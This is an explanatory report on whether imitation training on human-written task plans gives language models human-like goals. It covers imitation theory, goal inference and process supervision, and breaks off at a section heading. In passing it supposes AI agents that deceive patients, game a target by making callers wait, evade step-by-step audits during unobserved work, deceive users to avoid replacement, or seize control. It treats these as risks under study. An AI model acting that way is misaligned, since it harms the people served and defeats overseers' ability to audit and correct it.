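# Whether imitating human-written task decompositions gives models human-like overarching objectives

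## What human-written task decompositions are and what is in dispute

A task decomposition is a written breakdown of a task into ordered steps or subgoals, sometimes with the reasons for them. Recipes, project plans and repair manuals are examples. AI developers collect decompositions of long tasks written by people and train language models to produce similar ones. A model that learns this well can carry out tasks of a hundred actions or more. It is much less clear what else the model learns. People who write plans have aims and keep to certain limits in pursuing them. A model that imitates the plans may take on those aims and limits, learn only which step tends to follow which, or form an aim that no person had but that happens to call for the same steps.

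### From predicting text to acting

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Repeatedly picking a word from those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again produces whole documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build such models. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and produces a base model. Post-training then adapts the base model. It can use supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

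Imitation training, also called behavioural cloning, trains a model to give high probability to the next word or action in recorded behaviour. Pre-training on human writing is imitation in this broad sense, and human writing contains many plans. A well-known narrower case comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which hired labellers wrote the responses they wanted from the model and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce them before using any reward.

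For a recorded task with instruction $q$, observations $o$ and actions $a$, imitation training adjusts the model's internal numbers, $\theta$, to make this sum small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{<t})$$

The term $\pi_\theta(\dots)$ is the probability that the model gives to the action the person took at step $t$, given everything up to that point. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training heavily penalizes giving the recorded step a low probability. The formula does not refer to the purpose of the task, which matters only where somebody wrote it into the instruction or the steps, or where working it out helps to predict the steps.

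A model that writes text becomes an agent once a program connects the text to tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model and the harness is the ordinary code around the model. Suppose a user asks for booking software for a clinic. The model writes a line requesting a web search, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop of reasoning, acting and observing can run for hundreds of rounds. The user's goal is usually written in plain language at the top of the text, and the loop needs no separate component to store it.

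### Decompositions as training data

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) includes a simple decomposition of the task "Read book": walk to home office, walk to light, find light, switch on light, find novel, grab novel, find chair, sit on chair, read novel. The plan doesn't include the reason for switching on the light, but a person would see it immediately and leave the light off at noon.

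*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduces AndroidControl, a larger and more deliberate collection of 15,283 demonstrations of everyday tasks on Android phones. Twenty annotators worked on it over a year. For each task, an annotator first wrote down the overall goal, such as adding an alarm for Saturday mornings at 6am. Then, before every tap or swipe, the annotator typed a short instruction such as "set the hours to 6", as if telling someone else what to do. Each demonstration has an average of 5.5 steps, with a written instruction matched to each action. In training, Li and colleagues gave the model either the goal alone or the goal and the current step, and the model had to predict the action. The model therefore learned to act on the written steps but did not have to compose them.

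A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including its instructions, steps, actions and results. Agentic fine-tuning is further training of a language model on trajectories of multi-step tool use. In *Agent Data Protocol*, Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025) converted 13 such datasets to a common format, an alternating series of actions and observations with an optional slot for the reasoning behind each action. In Mind2Web, a set of human demonstrations on real websites, that slot was empty for every function call. Across all 13 datasets, the slot was filled about 84 per cent of the time, but most of those datasets consist of model output. Human demonstrations can therefore range from a reasoned plan to a bare series of clicks, which carries far less information about why the person acted.

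Some models are trained on plans written by other models instead of people. *Husky* (2024) trained models on solutions from a stronger "teacher" model, which solved problems one step at a time, writing out each step and its choice of tool. This kind of imitation, called distillation, can pass on only the human planning habits that the teacher had picked up, along with whatever the teacher added.

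Models find other plans through reward, with no written original to copy. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards final results, whatever steps led to them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early version, R1-Zero, trained without supervised fine-tuning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its rewards were simple rules that checked whether the answer was correct and in the right format. R1-Zero nonetheless developed habits such as checking its own work and changing strategy during training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) applies reward to decomposition directly. One model learns by reinforcement to split a task into parallel parts and hand them to copies that do not learn, which Kimi says happens "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". Even here, human plans are not wholly absent, since R1-Zero started from a pre-trained base model.

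Many training sets mix these origins. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), a high-level agent learned to issue the subgoals that people had given in words, and reward then pushed it towards subgoals that worked. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) starts from the history of real software projects, where programmers submit changes one at a time as "pull requests" and later requests extend or repair earlier ones. The researchers linked up to five related requests into a chain, forming a large job that people had already split into parts. A language model wrote the task description for each part, and the model GLM-4.6 completed the parts in order, building on its own earlier code. GLM-4.6 also scored the results for agreement with the programmers' code, and the researchers kept trajectories that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Nearly every word and action in such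 data therefore comes from a model, although the decomposition comes from people.

### An example, and what counts as an objective

Consider a clinic that wants to move from phone to online booking. A manager who has done this before writes a plan:

1. Survey how patients book now.
2. Choose booking software.
3. Transfer the patient records.
4. Run both systems for a month.
5. Close the phone line once calls fall below a set threshold.

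The purpose of the move is that every patient can book. None of the five steps states it.

Suppose an agent trained on many plans like this one takes over the job. The agent has an overarching objective if some aim selects among its steps, persists across them, and leads it to change the steps when they stop serving that aim. This is a definition by function. It requires no view on whether a model wants anything in the sense in which people do. In the clinic, an agent whose overarching objective was that every patient can book would behave as follows:

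- While transferring records, long after the survey, it would flag patients who have no email address, because they will have trouble booking later. The aim has persisted into a step that does not mention it.
- If the chosen software turned out to be unable to import the clinic's records, it would look for another product or another way of entering the records. It replaces a blocked means.
- If calls fell below the threshold in the first week, step 5 would call for closing the line and step 4 for keeping it open. The agent would settle the conflict by asking which choice leaves patients able to book.
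- It would stop once every patient could book. If some could not, it would carry on, even with all five steps complete.

The definition doesn't specify what the objective is. An agent determined to get the phone line closed could be just as persistent and resourceful. It might reduce the number of calls by making callers wait longer.

Judging a model also requires distinguishing its assigned goal from its standing aims and its norms. The assigned goal is the goal in the prompt for one task, here perhaps "move our booking online". A standing aim is one the model brings to every task, such as winning the user's approval. A model could pursue an assigned goal throughout a task and carry nothing over to the next one. Norms are limits on how a goal may be pursued, such as not deceiving the people affected. An agent that falsely told patients the phone line had already closed, to move them online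 sooner, would break this norm while serving its assigned goal. Evidence that a model keeps to its assigned goal is therefore weak evidence about its standing aims or its norms.

### Where the question comes from

Researchers studying imitation distinguished copying movements from copying goals well before language models existed. When eighteen-month-old infants watch an adult try to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy and fail because the adult's hands slip, they pull it apart themselves, copying the intended act even though they never saw it. *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models* (Verma and Rao, 2005) describes a program that did something similar in a small maze with three possible destinations. The program first explored the maze and learned how to reach each destination. It then received noisy observations of a teacher who took a detour and stopped before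 reaching the destination. From these it computed the probability of each destination, picked the most likely one, and went there by its own route, without the detour.

When the teacher's goal was still uncertain, the program weighted the action suited to each goal by the probability of that goal:

$$P(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) = \sum_i P(a_t \mid g_i, o_{1:t})\, P(g_i \mid o_{1:t})$$

The left-hand side is a probability for the next action given the record so far, which resembles what a language model learns to predict in imitation training. The right-hand side calculates that probability using goals $g_i$, but a model could also estimate it directly from regularities in which actions follow which. Verma and Rao removed that option by design, since they gave their program a list of possible goals and a variable to hold the current one. They also gave it a variable that switched to 1 on arrival and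 made it stay put. In AndroidControl, by contrast, the recordings contained no action for stopping, so Li and colleagues inserted one mechanically at the end of every episode. A model can learn to predict that marker from what the ends of recordings look like.

The question also stems from a distinction made in 2022 by Ought, a research organisation that built an AI assistant for reading scientific papers. Supervising outcomes means adjusting a system according to how well its results turn out. Supervising process means judging whether each piece of work is the right thing to do. Ought illustrated process supervision with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many such telescopes succeed. For the clinic, outcome supervision might reward the share of appointments booked online after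 three months, while process supervision would compare each step with what a competent manager would do.

Ought favoured process supervision, partly because it leaves no outcome measure for a system to game, and proposed breaking long tasks into short ones that people could demonstrate. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) later counted both imitating human steps, which includes training on human decompositions, and rewarding steps that humans endorse as process supervision. But the distinction between process and outcome supervision concerns what developers check, and a developer can approve every step without learning what the model would do if the steps ran out.

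### The three views

Work on training data often takes for granted that imitation gives models objectives. *daVinci-Agency* presents the structure of its pull-request trajectories as essential for teaching "persistent goal-directed behavior". Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on 239 of them raised its score on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, by 47 per cent of its original value. The gain could mean that the model acquired an objective, but a model that had only become better at predicting what programmers do next would probably score higher too.

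According to the anchoring view, learning long tasks from human plans keeps a model's goals and norms close to human ones. The clinic agent has learned from people who moved services online so that others could use them, so it would keep the phone line open for patients who cannot book any other way.

On the step-copying view, such training teaches a model to produce plausible next steps but doesn't give it a stable overarching objective. The agent would close the line at the threshold because plans of this kind end that way, and a small change in the task's wording might lead it to do something else.

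On the different-goal view, the training can produce a real objective that is not the human one. The agent might work steadily and inventively towards an empty phone line. As long as that aim and the clinic's purpose called for the same steps, its record would look the same as that of an agent that cared whether patients could book.

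## What copying the steps reveals about the goal

Imitation training can teach a model whole plans, even though it scores the model one step at a time and an overarching objective shows up only across many steps. Under one condition, a model that copied every step perfectly would also copy whole plans perfectly in the situations those plans cover. It is harder to tell what the model would do in other situations, and whether the steps reveal the goal behind them.

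### From single steps to whole plans

Let $h_t$ be the history at step $t$: the instruction, the observations so far and the earlier actions. Let $\pi_H(a_t \mid h_t)$ be the probability that a person takes action $a_t$ after that history, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ the probability that the model does. The environment (the booking software, the patients) also plays a part, so let $\mu(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ be the probability that it responds with observation $o_t$. When a person acts, a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps has the probability

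$$P_H(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, \pi_H(a_t \mid h_t)$$

When the model acts, the probability $P_\theta(\tau)$ has the same form, with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_H$.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written $D$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. To compute it, one draws outcomes from the first distribution and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

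$$D(P_H \,\|\, P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_H}\left[\log \frac{P_H(\tau)}{P_\theta(\tau)}\right]$$

The logarithm turns the products into sums. The $\mu$ terms appear above and below the line, so they cancel. This leaves the chain rule:

$$D(P_H \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim P_H}\Big[ D\big(\pi_H(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

The left side compares whole trajectories, while the right side adds up comparisons of single steps, each averaged over the histories that arise when people act. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) defines the distance between two ways of acting as the right side, and *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) equates behavioural cloning with minimising the left. The imitation loss $L(\theta)$, averaged over human data, equals this divergence plus a constant that measures how unpredictable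 people are, which no model can reduce.

Suppose managers choose equally often between two booking products, while the model chooses one 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The divergence at that step is about 0.02. Over a hundred steps with the same divergence, the total would be about 2.

No term in the sum can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. If the people in the training data found another method when one was blocked and remembered patients without email, a perfect copier would do so just as often, whatever was going on inside it. The anchoring, step-copying and different-goal views therefore all predict the same behaviour from it on the training distribution, and their predictions can differ only outside that distribution.

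Because the divergence is averaged over human histories, training also does little to constrain the model in rare situations. If a situation arises in one history in 10,000, even a divergence of 5, which is enormous for a single step, adds only 0.0005 to the total. A situation that never arises adds nothing, so if no recorded manager had the software vendor go bankrupt after the phone line had closed, the data don't determine what the model will do then.

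The order of the two distributions matters too. Giving a probability of 1 per cent to something people never do adds only about 0.01 to the divergence, compared with 4.6 for giving 1 per cent to something they always do. Training therefore penalises omissions much more than additions, but it still limits additions. If people never lie to patients in tasks of this kind, and the divergence over a whole plan is $D$, the model can lie in at most a fraction $1 - e^{-D}$ of its runs, which is 1 per cent when $D$ is 0.01 and 63 per cent when $D$ is 1. A close enough copy therefore keeps to human norms on familiar tasks, even if nothing in it represents them as norms.

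All of this depends on $\mu$ cancelling, which requires the environment to respond to the recorded history in the same way no matter who is acting. That requirement fails when people acted on something the record leaves out.

### Small errors in long plans

Models copy human steps imperfectly. If a model has an independent 1 per cent chance of departing from the human course at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without a departure is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. A departure can also lead to a sequence of steps that no person produced, where the model has fewer relevant examples to imitate and may make further errors.

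Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that if a model errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ per step on human histories, its total error over $T$ steps can, in the worst case, reach the order of $T^2\varepsilon$. The model can depart from the human's path at any step, and one departure can spoil all the steps after it, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the total error. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on web agents, warns that current training has the same problem, because the model learns in situations its teacher reached but then has to act in situations it reached itself.

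The quadratic growth is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that language models use. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that

$$J(\pi_H) - J(\pi_\theta) \le 8R\, \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the average total reward under any measure of success whose total lies between 0 and $R$, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies (ways of acting) that training chooses among, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Task length does not appear in the bound, so with a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, $\delta = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the model falls short of the expert by at most about 1.5 percentage points whether the task has ten steps or a thousand.

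This is consistent with the 37 per cent figure, which assumes that the error per step stays fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more information about the expert, so the error per step falls as tasks get longer. Their proof uses the chance that the model departs from the expert at least once during the task. The model's history and the expert's are identical until the first departure, so that chance is the same whether the model or the expert is performing the task.

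The result requires that one set of parameters serve every step, as in language models, and that the candidates include the expert's own policy. People who write plans differ from each other, and for varied experts the shortfall generally shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The requirement that the candidates include the expert is probably the weakest point. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no candidate matches the expert exactly, for example because the model has too little capacity, next-token prediction can choose a model whose error grows with the length of the sequence, even if a much better candidate is available. No training objective that adds up losses step by step avoids this in general.

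Measurements also differ from the simple calculation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of numbers and told them which entries to add to a running total, so that no planning was needed. Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns it had more likely than not made a mistake. Models made more mistakes later on when wrong answers were planted in the history. This did not happen with models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 executed more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

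A model that departs from the copied steps may still succeed, because it can correct itself. In tests reported in *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B corrected about 19 per cent of its erroneous steps. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the assumption that errors are independent and accumulate as a useful baseline rather than a law, partly because long runs often either go well or go completely wrong.

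Departures from the human steps matter to the dispute about goals because they put the model in situations unlike its training data, where the three views can predict different behaviour. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, about 63 out of 100 hundred-step runs will leave the human course at some point.

### Treating the goal as a hidden variable

Recorded steps contain evidence of why people took them, and a good predictor can use it. Suppose managers move a clinic's booking online either so that every patient can book (goal A) or to cut staff costs (goal B). Before seeing any steps, an observer gives each goal a probability of 50 per cent.

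Suppose each step comes in a patient-first version and a cost-first version. A manager could survey patients about how they book, for instance, or survey staff about how long calls take. Managers with goal A choose the patient-first version two-thirds of the time, and managers with goal B one-third of the time. A patient-first step is thus twice as likely under A. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal $g$ after $t$ steps:

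$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid g)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Each patient-first step doubles the odds of goal A, so three such steps raise them from 1:1 to 8:1, which is a probability of 8/9.

The probability that the next step is patient-first also rises, from 1/2 at the start to $\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{17}{27}$, or about 63 per cent, after three patient-first steps. A model that kept predicting 50 per cent would have a higher loss. Imitation training therefore rewards a model for predicting as if it had inferred the goal, whether or not it represents goals.

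Only steps that are more likely under one goal than the other help us infer the goal. Choosing booking software is about equally likely under A and B, and a hundred such steps would leave the odds at 1:1. Many steps in ordinary plans are like this, since people with different aims still have to transfer the records.

### When a model counts its own steps as evidence

The calculation is sound when a person takes the steps, but not when the model does. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to "move our booking online" without giving a reason. The agent's predictions start out evenly divided between A and B, so it picks the first step more or less at random. If that step happens to be cost-first, it enters the history, and the model predicts the next step as if a manager had chosen the first one for a reason. The odds move to 2:1 in favour of B. In one run out of six, the first three steps will all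 be cost-first, and the agent will then continue as if goal B had a probability of 8/9, even though nobody at the clinic has mentioned costs.

If no further information arrives, sampling in this way amounts to picking a goal at random at the start and acting on it for the rest of the task. The behaviour would look a lot like the pursuit of a human-like overarching objective, but the clinic didn't assign that objective, and another run from the same prompt could settle on the opposite one. An agent that switched back and forth between goals would be no better. The main problem is that the agent's predictions no longer reflect uncertainty about the goal at a point when it should be asking the clinic what the move is for.

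Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and trace it to a confusion between two kinds of evidence. An observation from outside tells the model something about the hidden goal or situation. An action that the model chose without knowing the goal tells it nothing. The correct update after acting therefore keeps only the observations:

$$P(g \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(o_k \mid g, h_{k-1}, a_k)$$

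The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action as an intervention, something the model itself brought about. In this formula, $o_k$ is what the model observes after action $a_k$.

In the simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The training data includes the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew. In that data, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A model trained on it also opens each box half the time and predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it opens, but it gets the frog in half of its attempts.

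The chain rule's condition fails in this case. The model's divergence from the expert is zero at every step on the recorded data, yet the model produces outcomes that never appear in that data. For example, a clinic manager might have phoned a software vendor to check that its product could import patient records before buying it. If the data omits the call, the model learns that managers buy a product and the import works. It can then buy a product that nobody has checked and proceed as if the import will work.

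Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out three times as often as the others. Their model imitated an expert who usually chose the best machine. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, only one of three runs settled on the best machine. Another run picked the same inferior machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. All three runs came to favour the best machine when the model treated its choices as interventions.

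*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who buys or sells on private information and always profits. A model trained on the trades alone learns that any trade leads to a profit. A larger model trained on more trades would learn the same thing, because the records leave out the trader's private information.

A related problem arises when a model can't tell how competent the actor it imitates is. In a game of three rounds, playing a diamond every time guarantees a win, and opening with a heart gives an even chance regardless of the later plays. Among random players, most winners opened with a heart, because few of those who opened with a diamond went on to play the two more they needed to win. A model that imitates the winners therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would have played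 the later rounds correctly after opening with a diamond. Similarly, a model that learned from plans of mixed quality might avoid strategies that need several good steps in a row.

Douglas and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that retraining a model on its own actions and their results fixes both problems. The imitation trader would see its random purchases lose money and stop treating them as proof of inside knowledge. But retraining also gives up some of imitation's appeal, because a model repeatedly retrained on its successful attempts converges on whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which may not be what a person would have done.

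A less drastic remedy is to put the goal in the record. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions", and they expect self-delusion to be negligible where the observations make the goal clear. If the clinic's prompt includes the requirement that every patient be able to book, a few randomly chosen steps can do little to change the odds the agent assigns to each possible goal. An agent with a vague prompt and a long task is more prone to self-delusion. Self-delusion is therefore one possible cause of goal drift, which researchers have measured in experiments on long tasks.

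### Why behaviour alone does not identify the goal

The clinic calculation started with two goals and a known probability of each step under each goal. Those probabilities depend on how competently people pursue their goals. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the competence has to infer both, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the observer cannot separate them using behaviour alone.

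"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a goal $R$, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a goal into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner makes the pair fit, because we can always choose the planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of the goal.

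Several quite different pairs therefore fit the clinic manager equally well:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Every patient can book | Fairly competent, with ordinary human lapses |
| No patient can book | Gets everything exactly the wrong way round |
| Take precisely the steps that the manager takes | Picks whatever scores highest at this moment |
| None | Produces these steps whatever the goal |

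Watching more clinics would not resolve this ambiguity, because the goals in each pair in the table predict the same steps at every clinic. More observation can help when two goals call for different steps. If the manager is competent, for example, the steps chosen in a town where many people have no internet access can show whether the manager wants patients to be able to book or wants the phone line closed. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, the ambiguity remains even though they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

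Preferring the simplest explanation, which is the usual response, may not identify the right goal. The last two rows of the table are about as simple as an explanation can be, since they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour itself. The second row is about as complex as the first, because it only reverses the signs of the goal and the planner. A realistic account of a person needs extra detail about which choices were mistakes, but this last step is a conjecture, and it rests on a formal measure of simplicity that may not match the biases of neural networks. The competing pairs exist even if the conjecture is false.

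The result does not show that imitation can never transmit human goals. A model that could predict what people would do in every situation could act as they do without settling on any row of the table. The choice of row matters when the model has to extrapolate beyond the situations in its training data, or when it pursues the goal by means that people didn't use. If the model competently pursued a goal with the wrong sign, the results would be disastrous for the clinic's patients.

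People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or an understandable mistake, which observation alone could not have supplied. A language model may have picked up similar assumptions from human writing, but the steps in a plan do not guarantee that it has. The assumptions also have to be right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the problem more generally and works out how far a person's behaviour can differ from that of an assumed planner before the inferred goal becomes wrong.

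### What stated subgoals and reasons add

Written decompositions contain more than actions, and the additional text can rule out many candidate goals. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot arm that hands a coffee mug to a person. If a demonstrator moves the mug along a curve, they might be avoiding a laptop, staying close to the person, or both. The instruction "Stay away" doesn't name the thing to avoid, but combining it with the curve often makes the purpose clear. The paper's method, which uses a language model to combine the two, performed up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

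Their simulation shows how far words can narrow the possible goals. It had five features, such as the distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug, and each could count in favour, count against or not matter. That makes 242 possible goals, leaving out the one in which nothing matters. A clear statement that the robot should avoid the laptop leaves 81. Statements about all five features would leave one, but only because the researchers chose the features in advance. If the person also cared about the noise of the arm, and nobody had mentioned it, three possible goals would remain.

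Variation between demonstrations provides another clue. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from the observation that people handle a feature consistently when they care about it, while features that the demonstrations leave unspecified vary widely. Their robot finds the features that vary, explains in words what it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address it. If every clinic plan included a month of running both systems, that would suggest that managers cared about continuity, though they could also have all picked up the habit from the same handbook.

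A stated reason changes the odds in the hidden-goal calculation in the same way. Suppose the plan adds that the phone line stays open "so that patients without internet can still call", and that managers with goal A are 20 times as likely to write this as managers with goal B. The odds on A rise from 8:1 to 160:1, or more than 99 per cent. Now suppose there is also a goal C, to avoid complaints from patients, which began level with A and makes every step and stated reason just as likely as A does. The evidence nearly rules out B but leaves A and C with almost 50 per cent each. A and C lead to different actions only when a patient can't book and doesn't complain.

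### Guarantees that do not need the goal

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes one way round the problem, an imitator that keeps harmful events rare without working out what the person wants. It maintains a list of candidate models of the person, weighted by how well they explain the person's past actions. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator hands the decision back to the person.

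Suppose two candidates disagree about closing the clinic's phone line. One gives closing it a probability of 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, with the rest on keeping it open. The imitator closes the line 10 per cent of the time, keeps it open 10 per cent of the time and asks the manager the other 80 per cent. It asks less often as evidence eliminates candidates. In a simulated travel agency with three demanding clients, the imitator asked about 490 times in 32,768 time steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left.

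Cohen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, if an event is sufficiently unlikely when a person acts, it remains unlikely when an imitator acts instead. They measure the divergence from the imitator to the person, the reverse of the direction in ordinary imitation training, so their bound strictly limits things that only the imitator would do. If managers practically never lie to patients, the theorem limits how often the imitator lies, whatever the managers' reasons for honesty. But the limit tightens slowly as the event becomes rarer under the person, so it is informative only for extremely rare events.

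The proof requires the true model of the person to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. Ordinary imitation training also produces a single network, with no list of candidates and no built-in rule for handing a decision back to the person when candidates disagree, so the guarantee does not apply to current language models.

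## Reasons to expect human goals from human plans

Without such a guarantee, the anchoring view has to depend on less formal arguments. There are five main ones, and some could be right even if others are wrong. For instance, a model might never do anything that no person would do, yet still lack a human goal.

### Supervising the steps

In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun favoured judging a system by its steps rather than its results. They worried that any measure of results a developer can write down tracks whether things seem good, which is not quite the same as whether they are good. A weak system raises its score by doing the job, but a stronger one may find it easier to tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institution that does the scoring. A system built from steps that people understand has less reason to do either, since nobody adjusts it according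 to its score.

Their example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular reader. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks each one for relevance, randomisation and bias, and discards those that fail. If any papers remain, it summarises them. Otherwise, it relaxes the question and starts again. People can demonstrate each of these steps, as well as how to split up the task.

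A component can check whether a study was randomised without having any goal concerning the reader's health. The system's purpose comes from how people arranged the components. The argument therefore supports expecting no harmful objective, which is a weaker conclusion than expecting a human one. It also depends on the components staying separate, and they are not separate in an agent that uses one network to write the plan, carry it out and decide when to stop. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that training a whole system on a single overall measure will almost always improve that measure, and that the parts soon lose their separate meanings as a result.

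Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, objects that the proposal confuses a plan with a hope. He imagines an AI working on cheaper lidar sensors for cars. The AI repeatedly thinks, prints out its next step and carries it out, while people audit a random sample of the printouts and train the AI on their verdicts. The plan is to do this auditing and training, and the hope is that the printouts describe everything relevant that the AI is doing. But nothing in the set-up stops the AI from using the time between printouts to work on something else.

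Byrnes also expects the audits to teach the AI more than the auditors intend. Auditors approve of a step partly because of what they expect it to lead to, so an AI that predicts their verdicts also needs expectations about the future. Byrnes thinks such an AI will probably come to prefer some futures to others. Those preferences would help it pass audits in familiar situations, so training would strengthen them, but they could diverge from what the auditors want in unfamiliar situations.

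Most of this criticism concerns Holden Karnofsky's version of the proposal, which allows hours of unobserved thought between printouts, and Byrnes assumes an AI that learns mainly by reinforcement. Part of the criticism doesn't apply to pure imitation, because a model that copies a plan someone has already written gains nothing by pleasing an auditor. But the imitation loss scores only the recorded steps, not how the network arrives at them, so the objection about unobserved thought still applies. Byrnes agrees that keeping the unobserved stretches short would remove his worry about hidden plans, but he doubts that a system limited in this way could do much useful work.

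Even complete success would not quite produce the human-like objectives that the anchoring view predicts. Byrnes compares an AI trained on audits of single steps to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will judge that one email at the Pearly Gates. The employee writes excellent emails but doesn't care whether the project succeeds, so an agent like this would have no overarching objective, human-like or not.

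### Being hard to tell from a person

No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) conclude that an AI that took control and then accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of anybody. Training a model to be indistinguishable from people pushes it away from such behaviour. They contrast this with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Most of the paper rebuts opposing arguments, including David Krueger's argument that optimal behaviour may be simpler to learn than human behaviour.

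The argument covers only what people practically never do. If 2 per cent of managers close a clinic's phone line early to meet a target, an imitator indistinguishable from them will do so just as often, or in 200 of 10,000 clinics. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Cohen co-authored, draws a much gloomier conclusion from the premise that imitation works. It argues that because people are agents, a model that imitates their writing should absorb "the full range of human goals", including self-preservation and the pursuit of power. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which Cohen also co-authored, likewise considers it plausible that pre-training on human writing leads a model to imitate human drives.

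These positions are compatible. A model could be very unlikely to end humanity and still deceive its user to avoid being replaced, as some people would. So the anchoring view could be right about where a model's goals come from even if those goals are unsafe.

When Grilo (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett replied that nobody has taken total control of humanity because nobody has been able to. He wrote that we have "zero data" on what people would do if they suddenly could. Grilo answered that most people stop wanting more long before that point, and that someone who received $10 million would rather invest it than take large risks to reach $10 trillion. Barnett thought many people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent would.

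Barnett's objection seriously weakens the claim about control, but it weakens the claim about extinction much less. He is fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want humanity to die out, though he notes that this is an extrapolation. Geoffrey Miller added that some people do want that, so it matters a lot whom the model imitates.

The difference between inability and unwillingness also matters in ordinary work. A manager who runs one clinic can't put much pressure on a software vendor, but an agent that handles bookings for 10,000 clinics could. The managers' plans don't show whether they held back out of decency or because they had no leverage.

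### Predicting plans by modelling what people want

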